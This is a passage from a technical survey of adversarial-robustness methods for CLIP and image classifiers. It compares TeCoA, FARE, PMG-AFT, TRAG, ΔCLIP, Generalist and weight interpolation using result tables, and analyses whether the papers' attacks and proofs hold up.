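Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the first standard method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). Let φ(x) be the vector of image x, ψ(t_k) the vector of the caption for class k, and f_k(x) the cosine of the angle between them. TeCoA minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}$$

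over a labelled training set, usually ImageNet. This is ordinary adversarial training with the caption vectors as a fixed final layer. In Mao and colleagues' tests, it raised robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

The loss contains captions only for the classes in the training set. As Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP*, training can therefore badly distort how the encoder represents everything else. Their own method, FARE, uses neither captions nor labels. It minimises

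$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

so that the attacked image gets the vector that the original CLIP gives to the clean one. Since a perturbation of zero is also allowed, the loss holds clean images near their original vectors too. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that for any caption t,

$$|\cos(\varphi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x),\psi(t))| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\|\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}\,\|\varphi(x)-\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2$$

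If the image vectors barely move, accuracy cannot fall much on any set of classes. However, the bound does not limit how far the vectors move on images unlike those in the training set, and FARE, too, trains on ImageNet.

FARE's fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy by changing the training radius, using 2/255 or 4/255.

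### Interpolation as a baseline

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, compared weight interpolation with a method of their own, PMG-AFT. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,p_{\text{orig}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

where p(x) is the probability that the network being trained gives to each class, p_orig is the same for the original CLIP, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first penalty keeps the network close to the original CLIP, and the second keeps its answers on attacked images close to its answers on clean ones.

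They fine-tuned a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on Tiny-ImageNet and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. The table gives mean accuracy over all 16 datasets. The attacks use an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% | 1.74% |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | 10.33% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.71% | 31.95% | 17.91% |

In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' plot of clean against robust accuracy, PMG-AFT does better than interpolation on both measures. But the plot shows interpolation as a single point, which is a poor test of a method that produces a whole curve as the mixing proportion varies. They don't report that point's scores or mixing proportion, and they don't name the two networks, which were presumably the original CLIP and TeCoA.

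The chord gives some idea of the rest of the curve. To match PMG-AFT's clean accuracy, a random choice between CLIP and TeCoA would have to use TeCoA for 33% of the images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack would then be 4.6%, 13 points lower than PMG-AFT's, if the attacker could see which model was chosen. To close this gap, a soup would also have to be much more robust than either CLIP or TeCoA, which seems unlikely because CLIP has almost no robustness.

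TeCoA was a weak parent in this experiment, though. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA's original recipe trained against only two steps of PGD and that later settings with ten steps worked better, so it uses the later settings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept two steps. The small training set may also have hurt TeCoA. When Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained both methods on ImageNet in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, PMG-AFT led TeCoA by only 2.9 points on clean images and 1.7 under AutoAttack. On their 14 datasets, PMG-AFT was still about ten points above the chord between CLIP and TeCoA.

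Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that interpolation is limited because it constrains the weights without optimizing for robust accuracy, whereas a penalty on the network's outputs can be part of the training objective. This is a good reason to prefer PMG-AFT to TeCoA as the robust network, but not a reason to avoid interpolation, since PMG-AFT also starts from the original CLIP and could be mixed with it.

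### What robust CLIP models lose on natural shifts

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, loses when fine-tuned with TeCoA or FARE. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet and several natural shifts, including ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The last column gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images under two AutoPGD attacks at 4/255. For the original CLIP, that figure comes from a version that takes larger images.

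| Model and training radius | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 87.8% | 59.6% | 68.9% | 0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1% | 70.5% | 32.5% | 80.1% | 58.4% | 47.6% | 35.7% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9% | 64.1% | 19.8% | 74.4% | 54.2% | 39.6% | 42.5% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5% | 67.3% | 40.6% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 53.4% | 17.4% |
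| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8% | 62.2% | 23.7% | 80.2% | 56.7% | 43.9% | 35.4% |

At 4/255, TeCoA loses less than one point on ImageNet but 51 points on ImageNet-A, where FARE loses 47. Testing TeCoA only on ImageNet would therefore miss its large drop in accuracy on ImageNet-A.

The ViT-B16 of Rebuffi and colleagues also did badly on ImageNet-A after adversarial training, but it improved on renditions and sketches. At 4/255, both robust CLIP models get worse on those too. CLIP's web training data probably included many drawings, so it had less to gain from relying on shape. The robust parent was the better one for drawings among the ImageNet networks, but with CLIP it adds little to a mixture except robustness, so there is little reason to include it when attacks aren't a concern.

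*Double Visual Defense* also tested models on nine datasets that are not variants of ImageNet. TeCoA and FARE trained at 4/255 averaged 25.0% and 23.8% under attack across all 15 datasets. Nie and colleagues reported scores about twice as high for the same two methods at the same radius. Their datasets were different, but this is another reason to doubt that their attacks were strong enough.

The usual way to soften the tradeoff is to train at a smaller radius, which can be compared with the chord on the 15 datasets. FARE trained at 2/255 has a mean clean accuracy of 63.8% and a mean robust accuracy of 13.4%. A random choice between the original CLIP and FARE trained at 4/255, with the odds set to give the same robust accuracy, would have 63.4% clean accuracy, so the extra training run gains 0.4 points. On ImageNet-A it does worse, with 40.6% against 44.3% for the random choice.

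If a mixture of CLIP and FARE is clearly above the chord, it also beats FARE trained at the smaller radius of 2/255, and it needs no second training run. A mixture of CLIP and TeCoA has to be more than 3.7 points above the chord to beat TeCoA trained at 2/255. These figures all use attacks at 4/255, and the models trained at 2/255 would look better against weaker attacks.

### Does the training data cause the loss?

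*Double Visual Defense* attributes the losses to overfitting, because ImageNet is much less varied than the web data CLIP was trained on. If that were the whole explanation, fine-tuning on web data should prevent most of the losses, leaving less for interpolation to recover.

Xing and colleagues tried this with AdvFLYP. They collected a million captioned images from the web and fine-tuned CLIP to match each attacked image with its own caption among the 256 in the batch, much as in CLIP's original training. The full method also penalizes drift in the image vectors and the predictions. The table compares its clean accuracy with that of PMG-AFT trained on ImageNet, using ViT-B/32 and a training radius of 1/255.

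| Model | ImageNet | A | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 59.75% | 29.71% | 65.10% | 39.47% | 33.28% |
| PMG-AFT, trained on ImageNet | 61.74% | 12.32% | 59.94% | 36.91% | 21.47% |
| AdvFLYP, trained on web data | 52.43% | 13.32% | 60.40% | 37.07% | 22.36% |

PMG-AFT loses 17.4 points on ImageNet-A, and AdvFLYP recovers only one. Overfitting to ImageNet explains why PMG-AFT does so well on ImageNet, but most of the loss on ImageNet-A seems to come from something else, perhaps adversarial training itself. A million training pairs may also be too few, since Xing and colleagues found that clean and robust accuracy both kept rising as they added more.

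AdvFLYP outperformed PMG-AFT on the 14 other datasets, with 55.84% clean accuracy and 37.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 54.25% and 33.89%. The original CLIP had 62.03% and 0.05%, so AdvFLYP's clean accuracy was still about six points lower.

### When mixing with the original helps

Work on ordinary fine-tuning suggests that one condition for recovering those points by interpolation is that the original model is good at the task. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) applied WiSE-FT with equal weights to several fine-tuning methods. WiSE-FT improved all of them on DomainNet, where CLIP does well without any fine-tuning. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs on which CLIP does poorly, the fine-tuned networks did better without WiSE-FT.

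Mixing the original CLIP model into its adversarially fine-tuned copy should help a lot on ImageNet-A, where the original is far better, but it will probably hurt on attacked images, where the original is useless.

The fine-tuned network must also stay in the same basin as the original. With WiSE-FT, an equal average of the two networks' weights is usually close to the best mixture. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that this was no longer true after CLIP was fine-tuned on masked images, and suggests that the new weights had left the basin that holds the original and most ordinary fine-tuned versions.

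This is a bigger risk with adversarial training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights further from their original values than fine-tuning on clean images did. That doesn't prove that there is a barrier, but it means we can't assume that results from WiSE-FT apply to adversarially fine-tuned models.

Sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights change, could help or hurt interpolation. In the quadratic approximation used earlier, more upward curvature along the line between two networks puts the loss of their mixtures further below the weighted average of the two networks' losses. But if the loss around CLIP is very sharp, this approximation may hold only in a small region, and a long fine-tuning run could end outside it. A measure of sharpness that averages over all directions might not predict either effect, because interpolation changes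 the weights along only one direction.

It may also help to average several robust models before mixing in the original. Wortsman and colleagues found that the interpolation curves from CLIP to its fine-tuned versions were nearly the same across training settings other than data augmentation. Soups of several fine-tuned versions lay beyond these curves, and interpolating between a soup and the original CLIP further improved accuracy on natural distribution shifts. If adversarial fine-tuning behaves the same way, tuning TeCoA's settings would help less than averaging several runs.

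*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces CARE, which combines CLIP models from different adversarial fine-tuning methods into one, and reports better results than any of them alone. All the models it combines are robust, so it doesn't test mixing with the original CLIP. *Tug-of-war no more*, which *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) cites, is more relevant here because it merges task vectors to reconcile accuracy and robustness in vision-language models.

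### Robust models that lose less

Interpolation has less clean accuracy to recover when the robust model already does well on clean images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) introduced TRAG, one of the newest fine-tuning methods. Like FARE, TRAG penalises changes to the image vectors, but it penalises changes more heavily in directions that are likely to carry meaning. It finds these directions by making small changes to the text encoder's input for each of 1,000 class names and recording how the output moves. Each image gets its own penalty, based mostly on the class names closest to it in the original CLIP.

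The next table shows results for ViT-B/32, averaged over 16 datasets, with training and attacks at 2/255. AGFT is a related method that trains on the original CLIP's predictions instead of fixed labels. The last column shows how many points of robust accuracy a user loses for each point of clean accuracy gained when moving along the chord towards the original CLIP.

| Model | Clean | Attacked | Robust points per clean point |
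| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 65.60% | 0.35% | |
| TeCoA | 49.20% | 26.33% | 1.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.08% | 31.99% | 2.7 |
| FARE | 57.09% | 29.34% | 3.4 |
| AGFT | 56.35% | 33.60% | 3.6 |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% | 5.8 |

If accuracy changes linearly between the two models, mixing TeCoA with the original CLIP loses 1.6 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, while mixing TRAG with it loses 5.8. A soup may do better than this linear estimate, but a soup of TRAG and the original can gain at most about six points of clean accuracy over TRAG, unless it exceeds the clean accuracy of both models.

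The direction-dependent penalty seems to account for only a small part of TRAG's lead. Cui and colleagues replaced it with one that treats all directions equally and kept the rest of their training procedure. They still got 58.69% clean accuracy and 34.44% accuracy under attack, both higher than for any older method in the table.

TRAG also has an adjustable setting, the weight of the penalty in its training loss. Raising it increases clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, and Cui and colleagues report that every weight they tried beat the older methods on both measures. Training with each weight takes only about four hours, so interpolation's main advantage, providing new settings without training, matters less for a model of this size.

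TRAG loses much more accuracy on some datasets than it does on average. Its clean accuracy drops from 83.51% to 62.78% on Food101 (food photographs) and from 43.72% to 22.80% on EuroSAT (satellite images). TRAG is also less robust on these datasets, so moving along the chord toward the original model loses only 1.0 robust point per clean point gained on Food101 and 0.5 on EuroSAT. Someone who mainly classifies such images could still gain a lot from mixing.

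The robust accuracies in this table may be too high, because Cui and colleagues used only two of the attacks in AutoAttack, with 20 steps each. They report 29.32% for a method called TGA-ZSR, but it scored 0.07% when Xing and colleagues retrained it and ran all of AutoAttack, even though they used a radius half as large. The two groups may have had quite different networks, or the shorter test may have missed a weakness. TRAG's lead will remain uncertain until someone runs all of AutoAttack on it too.

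### Adversarial training from the start

*Double Visual Defense* trains the image encoder of its model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images throughout, with no fine-tuning. Training used well over five billion samples drawn from a web collection of captioned images and took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs.

The table compares ΔCLIP with the version of the original CLIP that takes images of the same size. The means are over the same 15 datasets as before.

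| Test set | Original CLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, attacked at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| A | 77.5% | 46.1% | 21.6% |
| R | 89.1% | 91.3% | 81.5% |
| Sketch | 61.0% | 68.3% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| EuroSAT | 61.4% | 37.8% | 5.0% |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.4% | 71.2% | 54.6% |

ΔCLIP is more than twice as robust as TeCoA or FARE and loses only 2.2 points of clean accuracy on average. It can't fully replace CLIP, though, because it is 31 points worse on ImageNet-A and 24 points worse on EuroSAT. *Double Visual Defense* suggests that OpenAI's private training data gives CLIP an advantage on datasets like ImageNet-A. Results from OpenCLIP, which was trained normally on public web data, offer some support for this, since it scores 46.5% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as ΔCLIP.

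The comparison also can't show how much performance is lost to robustness, because ΔCLIP is larger than the original network and learned from different data. The right baseline would be a normally trained network with ΔCLIP's size and training data. But other work supports the general approach. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested AdvXL, a family of large image encoders adversarially pretrained on web data. The encoders kept strong CLIP-like accuracy on many datasets after being linearly mapped into CLIP's vector space.

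ΔCLIP can't be averaged with the original CLIP because the two differ in size and share no training. In principle, one could still follow the recipe of Croce and colleagues by fine-tuning a copy of ΔCLIP on clean images and mixing it with ΔCLIP. If the copy reached the original CLIP's mean clean accuracy of 73.4% but lost all its robustness, moving along a straight line between the two models' accuracies would lose about 24 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, which few users would accept. On EuroSAT, ΔCLIP has only five points of robust accuracy to lose and might gain more than 20 points of clean accuracy, so the same mixture could be well worth making.

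## Averaging specialist models while they train

A soup averages networks after their training has ended, so it works only if their weights have stayed close enough together for averaging to work. Another option is to train several specialist networks for a few epochs, average them, restart all of them from the average, and repeat. This keeps the specialists from drifting far apart, but it requires choosing the mixing proportions before training ends.

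### How Generalist works

Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generalist*, trained two networks of the same architecture side by side. One learner, θ_n, sees clean images, and the other, θ_r, sees images under ℓ∞ attack. A third, global network θ_g gets no gradient updates of its own. After every training step, it moves a thousandth of the way towards a mixture of the learners:

$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_r + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_n\big)$$

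θ_g is therefore a running average of recent mixtures, in which the last 693 steps carry half the weight. With batches of 128 images, a common size, that is less than two epochs on CIFAR-10. From epoch 75 on, the method copies θ_g into both learners every five epochs, and each learner then goes back to its own task. After 120 epochs, the method returns θ_g.

In the best schedule that Wang and Wang found, the robust learner's share γ stays at 1 until epoch 80 and then falls linearly to 0 at epoch 120. θ_g therefore contains nothing from the clean learner until epoch 80, and the reset at epoch 75 overwrites the clean learner with θ_g, so the clean learner's first 75 epochs have no effect on the result. In practice, the method trains one robust network, copies it, and then trains the copy on clean images for five epochs at a time, which is close to the recipe of Croce and colleagues.

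With γ fixed at 0.5, θ_g would average two separately trained networks for 75 epochs before the first reset. Wang and Wang found that this gave less robustness than starting γ at 1 and ending at 0.5.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, added a third learner that trains against ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞ learner's share follows the same schedule, and the other two split the rest equally. Resetting after every epoch raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but lowered clean accuracy and accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, because the learners had too little time to specialise. Resetting every seven epochs worked slightly worse than every five.

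Separate learners can also use different training settings, whereas joint training has to use one optimizer for everything. The best balance came from using Adam for the clean learner and stochastic gradient descent with momentum for the two robust ones.

### Results of Generalist++

The next table compares ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training with three versions of Generalist, named for what their learners train on. The attack is AutoAttack, with radii of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 128/255 (ℓ2) on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 and 64/255 on ImageNet. The last column gives accuracy on CIFAR images with noise, blur and similar damage at the highest severity.

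| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 87.32% | 46.11% | 53.97% | 74.83% |
| | Clean and ℓ∞ | 91.03% | 52.91% | 58.95% | 79.25% |
| | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 88.10% | 53.29% | 68.07% | 78.20% |
| | Clean, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 89.66% | 50.62% | 63.44% | 79.64% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 57.74% | 25.64% | 31.50% | 42.10% |
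| | Clean and ℓ∞ | 66.66% | 26.86% | 34.04% | 50.60% |
| | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 64.85% | 27.29% | 39.47% | 50.27% |
| | Clean, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 66.47% | 26.23% | 37.77% | 51.09% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 64.02% | 34.96% | 57.30% | |
| | Clean and ℓ∞ | 65.48% | 35.88% | 58.66% | |
| | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 64.92% | 35.86% | 58.98% | |
| | Clean, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 65.38% | 35.88% | 58.94% | |

All three versions beat ordinary adversarial training in every column. The gains are large on CIFAR-10 and small on ImageNet, where the 0.92-point gain under ℓ∞ attack amounts to 46 of the 5,000 test images. The ImageNet ℓ2 radius is only about a sixteenth of the radius Croce and colleagues used, so the ℓ2 results there provide little evidence about robustness to strong ℓ2 attacks. The CIFAR-100 baseline is probably weak, because a much smaller ResNet-18 reached higher clean accuracy (60.10%) with the same training.

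Stronger single-network methods narrow the lead. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. A ResNet-18 trained this way with a penalty weight of 6 scored 48.20% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.07% for Generalist with clean and ℓ∞ learners. But its clean accuracy was much lower, at 83.91% compared with 89.09%. For TRADES, *Generalist++* lists only a weight of 1, which gives 87.88% clean accuracy but 40.32% under attack. The paper's "union" score is the mean of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies, so it can't be compared with the union accuracy of the soups.

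The version with three learners does best on corrupted images, but it leads the version with clean and ℓ∞ learners by at most half a point. The clean learner therefore seems to matter more than the ℓ2 learner. The same ranking holds on CIFAR-10-P and CIFAR-100-P, which apply sequences of milder changes. Three learners raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 83.11% to 87.96% on CIFAR-10-P and from 54.28% to 62.96% on CIFAR-100-P.

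This comparison doesn't show whether any of these networks handles corruptions better than one trained without attacks, because Wang, Mo and colleagues didn't include one. Some of the other baselines have implausible scores. A ResNet-18 trained with MSD has 82.91% clean accuracy but only 48.03% on the mild changes of CIFAR-10-P, which suggests a fault in the test. The comparison with ordinary adversarial training looks more trustworthy.

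### What the theory assumes

Both papers prove a bound on the expected loss of the global network over all the tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any weights θ,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta_g) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta) + \frac{R_T}{T} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

Here T is the number of training steps and R_T is the regret, the extra loss the learners accumulate compared with the best weights for each task. Learners with less regret give a tighter bound on the global network.

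The proof requires the loss to be a convex function of the weights. It treats θ_g as an average of earlier weights and uses the fact that a convex function's value at an average of points is never above the average of its values at those points. If the loss were convex, no two networks could have a loss barrier between them, however they were trained. The theorem therefore assumes that the problem the resets are meant to solve doesn't exist. The regret is also not guaranteed to become small, because each reset pulls the learners away from the best weights for their own tasks.

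*Generalist++* adds a theorem about stability. Let ε_a be the most that replacing one training image can change learner a's loss on any test image, and let θ̄ be the global weights before the latest averaging. Then

$$\varepsilon_g \;\le\; \sum_a \gamma_a\,\varepsilon_a + C\sum_a \gamma_a\,\|\theta_a-\bar\theta\|^2$$

for some constant C. The last term stays small only if the learners stay close to the previous global network, so this theorem fits the method better. But it limits how sensitive the global network is to its training data and says nothing about how accurate it is.

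The proof also has a gap because it relies on the claim that the loss of an averaged output changes by no more than the weighted average of the changes in the learners' own losses, which is false for some convex losses. For example, with squared error, a target of 0 and two equally weighted learners, one learner's output could change from −1 to 1 while the other's stays at 2. Neither learner's loss would change, but the average output would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, and its loss from 0.25 to 2.25.

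### Averaging a network with its own past

Generalist's running average both mixes learners with different goals and smooths each learner over time. Smoothing alone is an older technique that helps against robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising late in adversarial training while accuracy on attacked test images falls.

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *MEAT* with a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training reached 45.62% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) but only 41.99% at the last. Averaging the weights over the course of training raised these figures to 52.79% and 49.88%. The averaged model still overfitted because more and more of the checkpoints in it were overfitted. Replacing the mean of each weight with the median, which discards outliers, gave 55.20% and 54.26%.

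Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training (PIAT), from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, feeds the average back into training. At the end of epoch n, it replaces the weights θ_n with

$$\theta'_n = \lambda_n\,\theta'_{n-1} + (1-\lambda_n)\,\theta_n, \qquad \lambda_n = \frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

and starts the next epoch from θ'_n. After the first epoch, the old weights have a share of only 18%, so the network can learn quickly. By epoch 120 their share is 93%, and each epoch moves the network only 7% of the way it would otherwise have gone.

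The table gives results for a WideResNet-32-10. The last row adds a penalty called NMSE, which pulls the network's scores for the clean and attacked versions of an image towards the same proportions.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 86.87% | 47.78% | 59.30% | 23.99% |
| Adversarial with PIAT | 85.56% | 48.35% | 60.09% | 29.47% |
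| TRADES | 82.13% | 50.38% | 57.99% | 26.76% |
| TRADES with PIAT | 82.08% | 53.73% | 59.78% | 29.25% |
| Adversarial with PIAT and NMSE | 85.04% | 53.83% | 61.04% | 30.07% |

On CIFAR-100, interpolation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, interpolation alone raises robust accuracy by only 0.57 points over ordinary adversarial training and lowers clean accuracy by 1.31 points. Most of the gain there appears only when the penalty is added. Using interpolation and the penalty together also reduces overfitting. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 0.83 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 4.97 for ordinary adversarial training.

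Averaging can matter even more when the training attack is weak. Fast adversarial training saves compute by using one-step attacks, but robustness to stronger attacks can suddenly collapse partway through training. Pan (2026) found in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* that the training loss hardly changes during this collapse, so training doesn't push the weights back. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout.

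These methods all average checkpoints from a network trained on one objective. Averaging can improve that network, but it doesn't add a specialist trained for a different goal or let the user trade robustness for clean accuracy.

### Does Generalist beat the chord?

Wang and Wang report all the scores needed to check this for clean and ℓ∞ accuracy. The last column below gives the AutoAttack accuracy at the point on the chord where clean accuracy equals Generalist's. The nominal networks have no robustness.

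| Dataset and network | Nominal, clean | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked | Generalist, clean | Generalist, attacked | Chord, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.04% | 84.32% | 44.37% | 89.09% | 46.07% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 93.30% | 87.32% | 46.11% | 91.03% | 52.91% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.74% | 60.10% | 23.87% | 62.97% | 23.96% | 11.7% |

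Generalist is far above the chord in all three cases. It also beats the adversarially trained network on both measures, so it would be above the chord no matter how accurate the nominal network was.

The answer is almost certainly the same for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, although neither paper lists a network trained only against ℓ2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the version with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 learners beats the ℓ∞ specialist under both attacks. The chord starts at that specialist and slopes down, as long as the ℓ2 specialist is worse under ℓ∞ attacks.

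A network trained for both goals can easily beat the chord, though. A ResNet-18 trained with half its loss from clean images and half from attacked ones reached 87.84% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 40.06% under attack, compared with 26.5% under attack for the chord at the same clean accuracy. Generalist scored 1.25 points higher than this network on clean images and 6.01 points higher under attack, but part of that lead may come from smoothing, which the jointly trained network didn't have.

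In Hu and colleagues' experiments, averaging checkpoints added 7.17 points of robust accuracy and 1.34 points of clean accuracy to a WideResNet-34-10. Generalist added 6.80 and 3.71 points to the slightly smaller WideResNet-32-10. Averaging checkpoints could therefore explain all of Generalist's gain in robust accuracy, while mixing in the clean learner probably explains most of its gain in clean accuracy. Keeping γ at 1 throughout training would test this directly, because it removes the clean learner but keeps the averaging and the resets.

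Wang and Wang also chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set, which favours both Generalist and the baselines. Because γ changes during training, choosing the checkpoint this way leaves it unclear what proportions went into the final network.

### Selecting points from trained curves

Wang, Li and Liu instead combine specialists along a curved path. In their basic method, they train each specialist alone for 150 epochs, then train the curve between the two for another 50. They train the curve with MSD, a variant of MAX that needs less compute, and keep the point on it with the highest accuracy under the attack that lowers its accuracy most.

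They also turned this into a search over a population of networks:

1. Train three specialists for 50 epochs each, against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.
2. Learn one curve from the ℓ2 to the ℓ1 specialist and another from the ℓ∞ to the ℓ1 specialist.
3. Pick a random point near the best one on each curve, and train it for 50 epochs against the norm that its curve left out.
4. Learn a curve between the two resulting networks, using all three attacks, and keep the best point.

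The random choice in step 3 keeps the population varied. A version that uses less compute trains only the ℓ∞ specialist from scratch, then fine-tunes two copies of it for five epochs each to produce the other specialists.

The next table shows results for a PreResNet110 on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks, with an ℓ2 radius of 1. The last column gives union accuracy.

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack | Union |
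| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ specialist | 85.00% | 49.03% | 29.66% | 16.61% | 21.85% |
| MSD, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 81.61% | 48.57% | 45.92% | 35.64% | 34.37% |
| One curve, ℓ∞ to ℓ2 | 80.90% | 48.19% | 48.63% | 38.05% | 36.30% |
| MSD, three norms | 81.35% | 40.14% | 48.58% | 47.50% | 38.35% |
| Population search, three norms | 81.76% | 46.21% | 51.86% | 46.23% | 41.47% |
| Population search with fine-tuned copies | 80.39% | 46.10% | 48.92% | 46.39% | 42.03% |

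Specialists fine-tuned from copies of one network work about as well here as independently trained ones. The population search's union accuracy is three points higher than MSD's, but Wang, Li and Liu didn't use AutoAttack, and these gains might shrink under it.

The selected point on the single curve is very probably above the chord too, although the table has no ℓ2 specialist. It scores only 0.84 points lower than the ℓ∞ specialist under ℓ∞ attack and 19 points higher under ℓ2 attack. Even if the ℓ2 specialist scored 70% under ℓ2 attack, it would need more than 47% under ℓ∞ attack for the chord to reach this point. Wang, Li and Liu describe the ℓ2 specialist's ℓ∞ robustness as relatively low.

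One baseline in *Generalist++* appears as RMC, the name of the curve method, in the tables but under a different method's name in the text. With a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, this baseline scored 50.00% under ℓ∞ attack and 58.92% under ℓ2 attack, while Generalist with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 learners scored 53.29% and 68.07%.

Combining the outputs of several networks from a curve is unlikely to help much. Zhao and colleagues found that such ensembles gained little robustness, because perturbations that fool one network tend to fool similar ones.

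### Compute and flexibility

With a ten-step attack, Generalist with clean and ℓ∞ learners needs about 9% more computation than ordinary adversarial training, because each adversarial update takes eleven forward and backward passes and a clean update takes one. Wang and Wang measured 397 minutes to train a ResNet-18 this way, compared with 414 for TRADES. Adding an ℓ2 learner roughly doubles the computation because it needs its own attacks. The population search takes 400 epochs, twice as many as the MSD baseline, although some of them can run in parallel.

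Once trained, a Generalist network runs as fast as any single network, but its balance between clean and robust accuracy is fixed. Changing the learning rates of the two learners moved the ResNet-18's clean accuracy between 88.25% and 90.45% and its robust accuracy between 41.86% and 48.03%, and each setting took a new training run. Changing the mixing schedule also requires more training, though schedules that differ only after epoch 80 could share the training up to that point. PIAT's balance is also fixed after training. With a trained curve, the balance can still be adjusted by choosing a different point along the curve, but this requires storing three sets of weights and testing each new point under attack.

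With a soup, the user chooses the balance at the end, and the specialists may need little extra training, since Croce and colleagues needed only ten extra epochs for each copy on CIFAR-10. Saving Generalist's learners just before a reset and mixing them afterwards should give the user the same choice. The learners would be only five epochs of training apart, so the mixtures would probably work, but neither Generalist paper reports trying this.

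## Whether a smooth path shows that the tradeoff is not fundamental

In the mixtures that work, clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls gradually as the normally trained model's share grows. This smooth path is not evidence that high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy are compatible and that ordinary training just ends up at the wrong weights, though that may be true.

The tradeoff is fundamental if no classifier can achieve both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy for the given data and threat model. It is geometric if some setting of the network's weights would achieve both, but training does not reach it. Both claims can be false, because a good classifier might exist but require more data or a larger network than anyone has used.

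A smooth path only shows that no barrier separates two particular networks. It gives no information about networks that lie off the path.

### A smooth path where no classifier can do both

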